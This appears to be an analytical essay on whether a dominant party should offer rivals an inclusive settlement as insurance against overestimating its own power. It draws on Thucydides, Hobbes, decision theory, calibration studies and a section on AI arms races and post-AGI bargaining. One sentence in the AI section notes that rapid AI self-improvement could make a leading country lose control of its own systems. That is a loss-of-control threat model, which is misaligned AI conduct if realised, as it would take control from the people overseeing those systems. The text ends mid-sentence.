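# Inclusive settlements as insurance against overestimating one's own power

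## What does it mean to treat a generous settlement as insurance?

An inclusive settlement is an agreement that guarantees weaker or defeated parties a share of resources, security or decision-making. Peace treaties, constitutions and power-sharing pacts can all take this form. The alternative is exclusion, in which the strongest side decides without the others and guarantees them no share. The choice belongs to the dominant party, the one that believes it is strong enough to impose terms on the rest.

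Most defences of inclusion appeal to justice or to the practical benefits of cooperation. The insurance argument appeals to the dominant party's own interest, and it starts from the possibility that this party has misjudged its strength. It has four premises:

1. The dominant party's advantage may be illusory: it may fail when tested, or it may not last.
2. If the advantage is illusory, a party that chose exclusion faces disaster.
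3. If the advantage is illusory, a party that chose inclusion loses less, because the settlement still protects part of its share.
4. If the advantage is real, inclusion costs little.

Therefore the dominant party should include the others.

As it stands, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because the argument lacks quantities. "May" could mean one chance in three or one in a million, and "little" could mean almost anything. We can name the quantities the argument needs by borrowing terms from ordinary house insurance.

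### Premium, coverage and chance of error

Suppose a homeowner pays $1,600 a year to insure a $400,000 house against fire, and the policy would pay out $320,000 if the house burned down. Whether the policy is a good buy depends on its price, how much of the loss it covers, and how likely a fire is. An inclusive settlement has a counterpart to each. The premium (c) is the fraction of everything at stake that the dominant party gives up by including others if its advantage is real. The coverage (h) is the fraction of its agreed share that it would still keep if it turned out to be the weaker side. The chance of error (e) is the probability that its advantage is illusory.

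If a dominant party offers its rivals a fifth of everything at stake, c is 0.2 and its own agreed share is 80 out of 100. If it then proves to be the weaker side and the settlement protects half of that share, h is 0.5 and it keeps 40. In this example, a party that excluded everyone and then lost would keep nothing.

| | Advantage is real | Advantage is illusory |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 100 | 0 |
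| Inclusion | 80 | 40 |

How large e must be before inclusion pays is a matter of arithmetic, and the answer moves with c and h.

The comparison with house insurance is imperfect in two ways. An insurer is an outside company that courts can compel to pay, whereas the dominant party's "insurer" is the rival that has just overtaken it. A homeowner can also look up how often houses burn, but a dominant party has to rely on its own judgement to estimate the chance that this judgement is wrong.

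### The Spartan offer of 425 BC

One of the oldest full statements of the argument is a speech that Thucydides gives to Spartan envoys in *History of the Peloponnesian War*. In the seventh year of its war with Sparta, Athens had fortified Pylos, a headland on the Peloponnesian coast about 45 miles from Sparta itself. The Spartans landed 420 heavy infantry on the neighbouring island of Sphacteria. The Athenian fleet then beat the Spartan ships in the harbour and cut the island off. Sparta's leaders came to see for themselves and decided they could not help the men. They agreed to an armistice, surrendered about sixty warships under its terms, and sent envoys to Athens.

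The Spartan envoys asked for the men and offered peace, alliance and friendship in return. Their main argument was that Athens had been lucky, and that people who succeed unexpectedly tend to reach for more. Sparta had recently been the greatest power in Greece, they said, and was now asking for terms because of "an error of judgment, to which all are equally liable", not because its resources had shrunk. They concluded that sensible people treat their gains as precarious and make peace while their fortune lasts.

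The envoys' speech contains all four premises. The error of judgement is premise 1, and it is hard to dismiss because a state can make such an error with its army and treasury intact. The envoys warned of the disasters that might follow a refusal (premise 2). They promised that an enemy who receives better terms than it expected feels bound in honour to keep them (premise 3). They also told the Athenians that they could keep what they already had and gain reputation as well (premise 4).

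Athens refused. Thucydides writes that the Athenians thought they could have the treaty whenever they chose, and "grasped at something further". Cleon, a popular leader, persuaded them to demand that the men on the island surrender first and that Sparta then restore four places Athens had given up under an earlier treaty. When the envoys asked to discuss this with a small commission, Cleon accused them of bad faith in front of the assembly, and they went home.

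For a while Cleon looked right. Later that summer he and the general Demosthenes stormed the island and took 292 prisoners, about 120 of them Spartans, and Athens turned away one Spartan embassy after another. Then Athens lost battles at Delium and Amphipolis and began to fear revolts among its allies. In 421 BC it signed the Peace of Nicias, under which each side was to return most of its conquests, but open war resumed within seven years.

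By 405 BC Athens had no ships or allies, and people were starving in the city. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that when news of the last naval defeat arrived, the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to others, above all to Melos. In 416 BC they had killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children, after telling the islanders that sparing them would look like weakness. Corinth and Thebes wanted Athens destroyed. Sparta refused, citing what the city had done for Greece in the Persian Wars. It required the Athenians to pull down their long walls and the walls of their port, give up all but twelve ships, take back their exiles and follow Sparta in war.

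The Athenian advantage of 425 BC held up when first tested but did not last, so it counts as illusory in the sense of premise 1. Athens's loss was severe, though the city escaped the destruction that Corinth and Thebes wanted.

The story is weak evidence for the argument. The envoys had soldiers to rescue, and any losing side has a motive to remind the winner that luck can change. Sparta had not followed this advice when it was in a stronger position. It had blocked an earlier Athenian attempt at peace, which a note in the 1919 translation of Thucydides dates to 430 BC. The envoys also may not have said these words, since the speeches in the *History* are reconstructions, as Binghamton University's *thuc study guide* points out. Thucydides was an Athenian general whom Athens exiled over a failed command in 424 BC, and he lived to see the city lose the war.

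Historians also disagree about what Thucydides thought of the offer. Nikolaidis (2021), in *Revisiting the Pylos Episode and Thucydides' 'Bias' Against Cleon*, reports that most believe he favoured accepting it, though some add that he need not have found the envoys' reasons convincing. Nikolaidis suspects that he thought them weak. Thucydides does write that the Athenians came to regret missing their chance after Pylos, but Nikolaidis cautions that this may be a judgement made afterwards, and that it describes the mood of 421 BC, when Athens had already lost two battles. In the twenty or so years between refusing the offer and surrendering, Athens also made many other decisions, including the invasion of Sicily, in which it lost a fleet and an army, so nobody can say that accepting in 425 BC would have saved it.

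A similar plea had the opposite outcome. *On Each Side Swords, And On Each Side Corpses* (2019) retells the meeting at which the Carthaginian general Hannibal urged his Roman opponent Scipio to accept reasonable terms instead of risking battle. "Nowhere less than in war do actual events respond to our expectations," Hannibal warned. Scipio turned him down and beat him decisively at Zama in 202 BC. Scipio's victory does not refute Hannibal's reasoning, just as a year without a fire does not prove that a homeowner was foolish to insure. But a list of proud victors who later fell is no evidence for the argument unless someone also counts those who, like Scipio, refused terms and won.

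### Three other reasons to be generous

Besides appealing to luck, Thucydides has the Spartan envoys argue, when they describe how great enmities end, that a treaty forced on an enemy leaves a debt of revenge, while moderate terms leave a debt of gratitude. Even a party that is certain to win may therefore prefer to make concessions to end resistance, because resentful enemies are expensive to fight and police.

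The Spartan envoys closed by proposing joint leadership, arguing that if Athens and Sparta agreed, the rest of Greece would defer to both. Athens could not get this by fighting on, and in exchange Sparta would get back men who mattered more to it than to anyone else. Both sides can gain from such a trade whenever they value different things. If one side cares mostly about a port and the other about a shrine, a division can give each nearly everything it wants, regardless of which is stronger.

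The envoys said little about fairness, perhaps because Athens was unlikely to listen. Arguing from fairness means claiming that the defeated are entitled to a share, however weak they are and whatever the victor stands to gain.

Of the arguments for a generous settlement, only the insurance argument depends on the dominant party's doubt about its own strength. If there were no chance that the party had overestimated its power, this argument would fail, but the arguments from fairness, trade and avoiding resistance would still hold. A party with real doubts has a reason to include even rivals that it thinks are undeserving, that have nothing to trade, and that are currently too weak to cause trouble.

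Buying off resistance is the easiest of the three to confuse with insurance, because both concern what the other side might do. A dominant party that buys off resistance expects to win but makes concessions to avoid the losses of a fight, whereas one that buys insurance makes them because it might not win. Real concessions often serve both purposes, so the motive is hard to infer from the terms.

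### Hobbes's law against pride

In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes bases his political theory partly on the claim that nobody is strong enough to be safe, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. A dominant party that compares itself with its rivals one at a time can therefore correctly judge that it is stronger than each of them and still overestimate its strength against all of them combined.

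Chapter 15 of the same book, "Of Other Laws of Nature", lists rules of reason for people who want peace. The ninth, a law against pride, is that everyone should acknowledge others as equals by nature. Hobbes supports it partly by observing that people who think themselves wise seldom win when they fight those who distrust their own wisdom. He adds that even if nature has made people unequal, those who think themselves equal "will not enter into conditions of peace, but upon equal terms", so the stronger must grant equality anyway. The tenth law, which follows from the ninth, is that nobody making peace should reserve a right that they would not allow to everyone else.

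The fallback has puzzled readers because Hobbes had started from natural equality and here seems to argue for it again. *Hobbes e a medida da desigualdade*, a Portuguese-language study of the passage, concludes that Hobbes did think people were unequal in mental ability, and that he played this down in the ninth law for the sake of political stability.

In Hobbes's law against pride, the remark about overconfidence supports premise 1 of the insurance argument. The fallback applies even without doubt about strength, because people who believe themselves equal will not sign a peace unless the terms are equal, even if the ruler is in fact superior and knows it. Strictly, this is buying off resistance rather than insurance. Hobbes does not discuss at this point that a party able to crush its rivals with little loss does not need their signature and may ignore the fallback. The law then gives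 that party a reason to share only if it doubts that it really could crush them.

### How each premise can fail

Premise 1 fails when the advantage is both real and lasting. Rome's advantage over Carthage after Zama was both, so Rome would have gained nothing if Scipio had softened the terms purely as a precaution.

A party can also overestimate its strength and still not need the insurance. Athens rejected the Spartan offer and lost the war, but the Spartans spared the city because they remembered its service in the Persian Wars. If the eventual winner would show restraint anyway, exclusion is less disastrous than premise 2 implies, so the settlement protects the loser from less.

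The trouble with premise 3 is enforcement. Hobbes opens the chapter that contains the law against pride by insisting that people must keep their agreements, but he adds that agreements resting on mutual trust are not valid while either side has reason to fear that the other will not perform. He thought that only a power able to punish both sides could remove that fear. Athens and Sparta had no such power above them. When the talks of 425 BC broke down, Athens alleged a breach of the armistice and kept the sixty ships. After the peace of 421 BC, the Spartan commander at Amphipolis refused to hand the town back, saying that he could not do so against the will of its allies in the region. This is a commitment problem, the difficulty of trusting a promise that its maker will later have both the power and a reason to break. It is a serious problem for this kind of insurance, because the dominant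 party needs the promise kept just when its rival has become the stronger side.

Premise 4 can fail even when the share on offer looks small. In 425 BC Sparta asked Athens for 420 men, a small concession compared with an empire. After capturing the survivors, Athens threatened to execute them if the Peloponnesians invaded its territory again, as they had in most years of the war. Releasing the men would have meant giving up that threat, so the premium also included the protection it gave the Athenian countryside.

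## How likely must error be before inclusion pays?

The minimum chance of error at which inclusion is worthwhile can be calculated from the premium and the coverage. The calculation assumes that the dominant party values resources in proportion to their amount, so a guaranteed half of everything is worth as much to it as a coin toss for the whole. A risk-averse party would prefer the guaranteed half and would choose inclusion at a lower chance of error.

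### The break-even chance

Let full control be worth 1 and total loss 0. A party that excludes its rivals gets 1 if its advantage is real, which has a probability of 1 − e, and 0 if the advantage is illusory. On average, exclusion is therefore worth

1 − e

A party that includes its rivals keeps 1 − c if its advantage is real. If the advantage is illusory, it keeps only the covered fraction of that share, h(1 − c). Multiplying each result by its probability and adding them gives the average value of inclusion:

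(1 − e)(1 − c) + e·h(1 − c)

Inclusion is the better choice when the second expression is larger than the first. After cancelling the common terms, this means

e·h(1 − c) > (1 − e)·c

On the left is what the settlement saves if the party turns out to be weak, multiplied by the chance that it is. On the right is the premium, multiplied by the chance that the party never needed the protection. Solving for e gives the break-even chance:

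e > c / (c + h(1 − c))

In the earlier example, where c was 0.2 and h was 0.5, the break-even chance of error is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one in three. A party that thinks its chance of error is lower than this does better on average by excluding everyone.

The same formula gives these break-even chances for other terms:

| Premium (c) | Full coverage (h = 1) | Half coverage (h = 0.5) | One-tenth coverage (h = 0.1) |
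|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% |

With full coverage, the break-even chance of error equals the premium. To justify giving away 5%, a party needs at least a one-in-twenty chance of error. To justify an even split, it needs at least a one-in-two chance, even if its rivals would fully honour the bargain.

The chance of error needed to justify a settlement rises quickly as the settlement protects less. Giving away 5% breaks even at about a 9.5% chance of error if the settlement would protect half of the party's share, and at about 34% if it would protect only a tenth. Giving away 1% to protect a tenth requires roughly the same chance of error as giving away 5% to protect half. A dominant party could therefore give away about five times as much for a promise that its rivals would half keep as for one that they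 would almost entirely break.

### Reprisals and restraint

So far the worst outcome has been losing everything at stake. A party that excluded others and then lost may suffer something worse, as the Athenians expected to when they remembered Melos. Let d be the additional cost of reprisals that falls only on a party that chose exclusion and lost. If d is 1, reprisals are as much worse than total loss as total loss is worse than full control. Exclusion is then worth (1 − e) − e·d, and the break-even chance becomes

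c / (c + h(1 − c) + d)

For a party that gives away 5% with half coverage, a reprisal cost d of 1 lowers the break-even chance from about 9.5% to about 3.3%. With one-tenth coverage, it falls from about 34% to about 4.4%. Coverage hardly matters when reprisals are this severe, because the main benefit of inclusion is avoiding them. The settlement must actually prevent the revenge, however. If the new victor would punish former partners as harshly as former oppressors, the party would face the same reprisals under either choice, and d would drop out of the comparison.

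If the victor would be merciful, error must be more likely before inclusion is worthwhile. Athens, for example, refused to settle and lost, but survived as a city. Suppose a party could expect to keep 30% of everything even after excluding its rivals and losing to them (d = −0.3). Giving away 5% with half coverage would then break even when the chance of error is about 22%. If the victor would leave an excluded party as much as an included one, inclusion is not worthwhile at any chance of error.

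The calculation shows that the strength of the insurance argument depends on c, h and d. People who make the argument tend to present it as an obvious choice between ruin and a small loss. This assumes that sharing gives up little and that the settlement would hold or prevent serious reprisals. Those assumptions may be true in a particular case, but they don't follow from logic alone.

### Why stated confidence is a poor guide to e

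The simplest way to estimate e is to ask the dominant party how sure it is. If its leaders say they are 99% sure of their superiority, e would be 1%, too low to justify a 5% concession in any column of the table. This estimate is reliable only if the leaders are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 99% certain are true 99% of the time.

Most people are not well calibrated. In a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, described in the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people who were 100% sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions tended to be right only 70% to 85% of the time. Alexander (2017) writes in *Probability and Predictions* that people who say they are 99% confident in their answers to trivia questions are wrong about 20% of the time.

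National security officials are overconfident too, though they have more practice than quiz-takers and better reasons to be careful. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending advanced military education programmes in Canada, Europe and the United States. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about military, economic and political affairs was true. All nineteen groups that took the survey were overconfident. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

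If a dominant party's advisers were wrong this often about its strength, e would be above 25% even when they were completely certain. That would justify giving away 5% with half coverage, but not necessarily with one-tenth coverage.

The 25% should not simply be copied into the formula. Most of the survey questions concerned present facts, such as whether NATO members outspend the rest of the world on defence, and the error rate depends on how hard the questions were. The officials also put less effort into a survey than they would into a real decision, so Friedman treats the answers as a measure of intuition. More deliberate work can produce different results. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes that found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit. Studies of American intelligence judgements found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence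 on others, or early overconfidence that declined with time.

Another of Friedman's experiments bears more directly on rivals who each think they are stronger. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%. Across 280 pairs they added up to 110%, which suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Friedman links this to wars in which both sides overestimate their chances. A ruler who considers only their own side's chance of winning may get a more flattering estimate than one who also considers the rival's.

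Warning officials about overconfidence makes their estimates slightly more accurate. Friedman had some officials spend about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants before they answered. Their average Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth (lower is better), was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who received no warning. Both groups did worse than the 0.25 that anyone can score by answering "50%" to every question.

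### The optimizer's curse

Even an unbiased party has reason to distrust the estimate behind its chosen plan. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that when people estimate the value of several options and pick the one that looks best, they should expect it to turn out worse than they estimated. Each estimate contains some error, and an option is more likely to look best if its value was overestimated.

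Their illustration has three options that are all truly worth zero. The estimates are right on average, but each misses by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by that much on average. With thirty such options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

The effect shrinks when one option really is much better than the others, though more slowly than first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixes an error in the original simulation, gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart. The original paper gave 0.22. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is only 0.07, and the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time.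 A party whose lead really is enormous therefore has little to fear from this source of error.

If a government compares ten campaign plans and adopts the one with the highest forecast chance of success, that forecast is probably too high. The same bias can arise across governments. If several states of similar strength assess their prospects, each with some random error, the one that decides to dominate the others is likely to be the one that overestimated its prospects most. An observer who knew only that a state had decided to dominate others would therefore have some reason to doubt its estimate.

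Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates by Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The decision-maker starts with what usually happens in similar cases and moves towards the new estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. To estimate e this way, a dominant party needs to know how often parties like it have failed.

### How often do much stronger sides fail?

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) provides one such base rate. It examines 197 wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 1998. Arreguín-Toft measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's total, because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere, and counted a war only if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's, which means the full figure was at least ten times as large.

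The weaker side still won nearly 30% of these wars. Arreguín-Toft, in the later book *How the Weak Win Wars*, extends the record to 200 wars up to 2003 and puts the stronger side's success rate at 71.5%. That rate fell in every half-century:

| Period | Wars won by the stronger side |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 48.8% |

If we use the overall failure rate of 28.5% as e, it would justify giving away 5% with half coverage, but not 20%, which requires an e of 33%. The rate for 1950 to 1999, about 51%, would justify both. The choice of period can therefore change the answer, and we can't tell from history which period a new case resembles.

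Arreguín-Toft's explanation for the failures fits premise 1 well. The stronger sides usually had the men and resources they thought they had, but they were wrong to think this would let them impose terms. On Arreguín-Toft's measure, the United States and its allies outweighed North Vietnam by about 53 to 1. Strong sides tended to fail when the two sides fought in different ways, such as when a conventional army faced guerrillas who avoided battle. Weaker sides won 63% of those wars, but only 24% of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy. Fighting in different ways made wars longer, and long wars wore down political support in the stronger country, whose leaders had often expected a quick victory.

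The rate of 28.5% is still an unreliable proxy for e, for two reasons besides the choice of period. First, Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars, including the Korean War, as failures for the stronger side. That makes sense for a study of whether strong states get their way, but a draw is very different from a defeat. Second, the record contains only conflicts that became wars. Weak parties that expect to lose often give in without fighting, so the count omits cases in which the dominant party's superiority worked as it hoped.

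In the calculation, 0 stands for total loss, but most of the defeated strong sides in this record ended far above it. The United States, for example, withdrew from Vietnam with its own territory and government intact. Arreguín-Toft reports an argument by the political scientist Andrew Mack that strong states fight small wars with less determination because their survival is not at stake.

A colonial power deciding whether to share the government of a colony could start from a base rate of something like 28.5%, because it stands to lose control of the colony. But a state deciding whether to share power with a rival that might one day conquer it needs to know how often dominant states are overtaken, which Arreguín-Toft did not count.

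A party can adjust its starting figure for what it knows about its own case. Suppose 100 parties all believe they are dominant and 30 of them are wrong. Their analysts confirm the advantage in 90% of the cases where it is real and 40% of those where it is illusory, so they confirm 63 real advantages and 12 illusory ones. A party whose analysts confirm its advantage should therefore put its chance of error at 12 in 75, or 16%. If the analysts would confirm 90% of advantages whether real or illusory, their confirmation is worthless and the chance of error stays at 30%.

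### Would a lead in AI be a real advantage?

Some possible kinds of superiority have no track record, so a country that expects to dominate others through artificial intelligence cannot check how often that has worked. The researcher Eric Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can have justified confidence in such a victory.

Part of Drexler's case is that a leader may misjudge what its rivals know and own. A competitor may have made secret progress or stolen the leader's. It may also find a new algorithm that does the same work with far less computing power, which would make a lead in computer chips matter less than it seemed to. Drexler's example of an undetected intrusion is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that came to light in 2023 after years inside critical American infrastructure. Secrecy also prevents analysts from knowing everything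 their own government knows and from judging how far to trust its classified claims.

Drexler also doubts that better AI would translate directly into military superiority. Systems that work well in controlled conditions often fail against an opponent trying to defeat them, and weapons from tanks and machine guns to small drones have performed differently in war than people expected. In a war where both sides use AI, each might face weapons and countermeasures that nobody has yet seen.

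A state that believed it was losing the race might also attack before the leader could use its advantage. Drexler mentions, among other possibilities, a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, which could disable data centres over hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. A leader could be right about its technological superiority and still be attacked, so the threat is only partly a reason to insure against error. It is also a reason to offer rivals enough that they don't resist.

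Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the first party to build advanced AI may not gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of all the others. A slight lead might not be enough, and a large one may be hard to build if catching up is easier than pushing ahead. They also argue that AI companies could not prevent the most capable states from stealing their models, and that rivals might sabotage or bomb a project that was about to succeed.

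An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, could open up a large lead before any of this happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid development would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case it would not hold the advantage either. Their reply is sound, but it establishes only a risk, and a leader might still keep control and win.

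These arguments are good reasons to reject a value of e close to zero, but they don't yield a number. Drexler estimates no probability and accepts that one side might eventually become able to dominate the other, perhaps clearly enough for both to see it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call their own arguments inconclusive. But Drexler's recommendation may not need a large e, because the early steps it proposes, such as joint work on safety standards and verification methods, are supposed to require almost no strategic sacrifice. If c really is close to zero, even a small chance of error is enough to justify them.

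### Can a tiny chance of disaster justify any concession?

A sceptic might worry that if a small chance of error can justify a concession, the argument sets no limit on how much to concede. Every dominant party has some chance of being wrong about its own power, and its rivals could cite that chance to demand a quarter of everything, then half, then nearly all of it.

Solving the break-even formula for c instead of e gives the largest premium that a given chance of error can justify:

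c = e(h + d) / (1 − e + e·h)

With full coverage and no reprisals, the largest justified premium equals e, the chance of error. A one-in-a-million chance of error justifies giving up at most a millionth of what is at stake. With half coverage, a 1% chance justifies a premium of about 0.5%, and a loss of 1 from reprisals raises that to about 1.5%. A party that is 1% likely to be wrong therefore has no reason, on these grounds, to offer an even split.

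The limit weakens as d grows. Suppose a party that excluded its rivals and lost would be exterminated, and it considers this a hundred times as bad as losing everything else. A 1% chance of error would then justify almost any concession. The sceptic's worry is reasonable in such cases, because nobody can measure d and a frightened or manipulative adviser can always propose a higher value.

A party in this position should ask how much of the disaster the concession would prevent, because d counts only reprisals that inclusion averts. It should also ask whether the concession creates a similar danger. Giving a hostile rival territory or weapons might add a small chance that the rival grows strong enough to destroy the party that made the offer. If that added chance is as large as the one the settlement removes, the two cancel out, however terrible the disaster would be.

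## How do attitudes to risk change the answer?

The break-even formula assumes that half of everything is worth exactly half as much as all of it. Few people value money that way. Most would take a guaranteed salary of $45,000 over a coin toss between $100,000 and nothing, even though the toss pays $5,000 more on average, because the first few thousand dollars buy food and shelter and the last few thousand buy extras. Each additional unit of a resource adds less value than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns.

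A party's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the guaranteed amount it values exactly as much as the gamble. Comparing this amount with the gamble's average payout shows how strongly the party's attitude to risk affects its valuation. Suppose a party values resources by their square root, so that 100 units are worth 10 to it and 0 units are worth 0. A coin toss between 100 units and nothing is then worth 5 to it on average, the same as a guaranteed 25 units. Its certainty equivalent is therefore 25 units, although the toss pays 50 on average. This party is risk-averse, and would give up as much as half of its average winnings to avoid the toss.

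### A contest for nearly everything

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies this idea to the United States and China using a model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In the model, if the two countries don't reach an agreement, one of them will use AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If they settle instead, they divide the 10,000 between them.

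Both sides care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so Forethought measures value by the base-10 logarithm of resources. One unit is worth 0, ten are worth 1, a hundred are worth 2, and 10,000 are worth 4. A side with a chance p of winning therefore values the contest at 4p, and its certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) units.

At even odds, that comes to 10², or 100 units. An even split would guarantee each side 5,000, fifty times as much. The two sides together need only 200 units to be willing to settle, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over. The surplus shrinks as the odds become more uneven:

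| Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's certainty equivalent | Weaker side's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Unless the outcome is certain, some division, though not necessarily an even one, is better for both sides than the contest. The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.7, so a side with probability p of winning accepts an even split only if 4p is below 3.7. Both sides accept an even split if each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning.

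Compared with values proportional to resources, Forethought's logarithmic values lower the break-even chance for an even split from 50% to 7.5%. The change can be even larger for a settlement that protects little, as these figures show (author's own calculation):

| Terms of the settlement | Break-even chance, proportional values | Break-even chance, logarithmic values |
|---|---|---|
| 5% premium, full coverage | 5% | 0.6% |
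| 5% premium, one-tenth coverage | 34% | 0.7% |
| 50% premium, full coverage | 50% | 7.5% |
| 50% premium, one-tenth coverage | 91% | 10% |

Coverage hardly matters in the right-hand column because a tenth of 5,000 units is still 500 times what an excluded loser would have.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the loser keeps a single unit. If the loser kept 1,000 units instead, a side would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed about 70%. Most of the defeated strong sides in Arreguín-Toft's record of unequal wars were closer to this milder case. If the loser kept nothing, defeat would have a value of minus infinity, and even a tiny chance of losing would justify almost any concession. Forethought's figures are best read as illustrating what happens when defeat is close to total.

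### When the stronger side overestimates its chances

Forethought assumes that both sides agree on the odds, so neither has misjudged its strength. This report's own calculations, below, extend the model to cases where one side has misjudged its strength.

Suppose the dominant party believes it has a 99% chance of winning. It will refuse anything less than about 9,120 units. If its true chance is 90%, it should accept anything above about 3,981. It therefore refuses an even split that would have left it better off. It would even refuse 9,000 units, which its rival could reasonably offer, since the rival would rather keep the remaining 1,000 than take a 10% chance of winning.

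Now suppose the dominant party values resources in proportion to their amount. The contest is worth about 9,900 units to it at a 99% chance of winning and about 9,000 at 90%, so it refuses the even split in either case. Learning that its chance is 90% rather than 99% would change its answer only to offers between about 9,000 and 9,900 units.

Risk aversion also makes a bargain more likely to survive when both sides are overconfident. Friedman's officials gave estimates for opposite statements that added up to 110%. If two equally matched rivals made the same error, each would put its own chance of winning at 55%. Rivals with proportional values would each demand 5,500 of the 10,000 units, and no division could satisfy both. Rivals with logarithmic values would each settle for about 158. For them, bargaining would fail only if both put their chances above about 92%.

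### What a party wants its share for

Whether a logarithm is a reasonable measure depends on the party's aims. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik considers rival value systems racing to build the AI that will control the future. Some would be risk-neutral, caring only about the average outcome. If a risk-neutral party's aims conflict completely with its rival's, it gains nothing from a division that matches its odds of winning, and it loses by accepting less. A risk-neutral party has a reason to settle only if the two sides want different things and can trade.

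Other parties need very little. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and has hardly any use for the rest of the universe. A small guaranteed share gives her nearly everything she wants, while her chance of winning the contest alone might be tiny.

Tomasik adds that a compromise is attractive even if only one side is risk-averse, which is why insurance companies and their customers can both gain from a policy. In Forethought's model, a risk-neutral party with a 90% chance of winning would want just over 9,000 units, and a risk-averse rival would settle for 3 units. They could agree that the dominant party gets 9,500 and the rival gets 500. The dominant party would be selling insurance to its rival, and it would gain from the deal even if it had judged its strength correctly.

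A party that values each additional share more than the last may prefer gambling to settling. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this agent, half the matter in the universe is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would prefer a coin toss for everything unless it were guaranteed at least 71%. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but a ruler who wants to govern unchallenged may be similar, because sharing power would not give them any of what they want.

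Some disputes don't fit any of these curves. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something sacred seems to make them less willing to compromise. They may be more willing if the concession offered in return is also sacred.

### Rules that need no exact probability

A party that distrusts its estimate of e might prefer a decision rule that does not require one, such as maximin. Under maximin, the party compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the least bad. In the original example, with a premium of 20% and half coverage, the dominant party's worst outcome is 0 under exclusion and 40 under inclusion, so the party chooses inclusion.

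A party following maximin would accept an inclusive settlement even if its chance of overestimating its power were one in a billion. It would also agree to give away 99%, since a protected fraction of the remaining 1% is still better than nothing. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, calls maximin an extreme form of risk aversion and suspects that very few people would adopt it for reasons of risk. Maximin is a poor basis for the insurance argument because it sets no sensible limit on concessions.

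Minimax regret does set a limit. Regret is the gap between what a party gets and the most it could have got by choosing differently, and the party picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the same example, a party that excludes its rivals and turns out to be weak gets 40 units less than if it had included them. A party that includes them and turns out to be strong gets 20 less than if it had excluded them, so the rule favours inclusion.

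More generally, this rule favours inclusion whenever the premium, c, is smaller than the protected amount, h(1 − c). With one-tenth coverage (h = 0.1), a party would give away 5% to protect 9.5%, but not 20% to protect 8%. A risk-neutral party would make the same choices if it put its chance of error at 50%. The rule's weakness is that a party with excellent evidence of its superiority has to act as though it had no idea who was stronger.

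Ambiguity aversion makes some use of the evidence. An ambiguity-averse party dislikes not knowing the odds, and it gives extra weight to the less favourable estimates. Suppose its advisers can say only that e is between 1% and 15%, and a settlement would cost 5% with half coverage:

| | e = 1% | e = 15% | Equal weights | Three-quarters weight on the worse estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 0.990 | 0.850 | 0.920 | 0.885 |
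| Inclusion | 0.945 | 0.879 | 0.912 | 0.895 |

A party that weights the estimates equally excludes its rivals, but one that gives more weight to the pessimistic estimates includes them. Giving them more weight seems a reasonable way to be cautious about a contest with no track record, where any single figure for e would be a guess.

The same pessimism can also count against a settlement. If the party thinks coverage could be anywhere from a tenth to a half, its pessimistic score for inclusion falls from 0.895 to 0.853, and it would exclude its rivals because it doubts their promises more than its own strength.

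### Caution about risk itself

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, explains risk aversion through diminishing returns. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that a rational person may also give extra weight to worse outcomes, even if each additional unit of value matters as much as the last.

Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. To score an option, a person starts with its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement. The standard theory multiplies each improvement by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak first applies a risk function, r, to that probability. For an option with two possible outcomes, the score is

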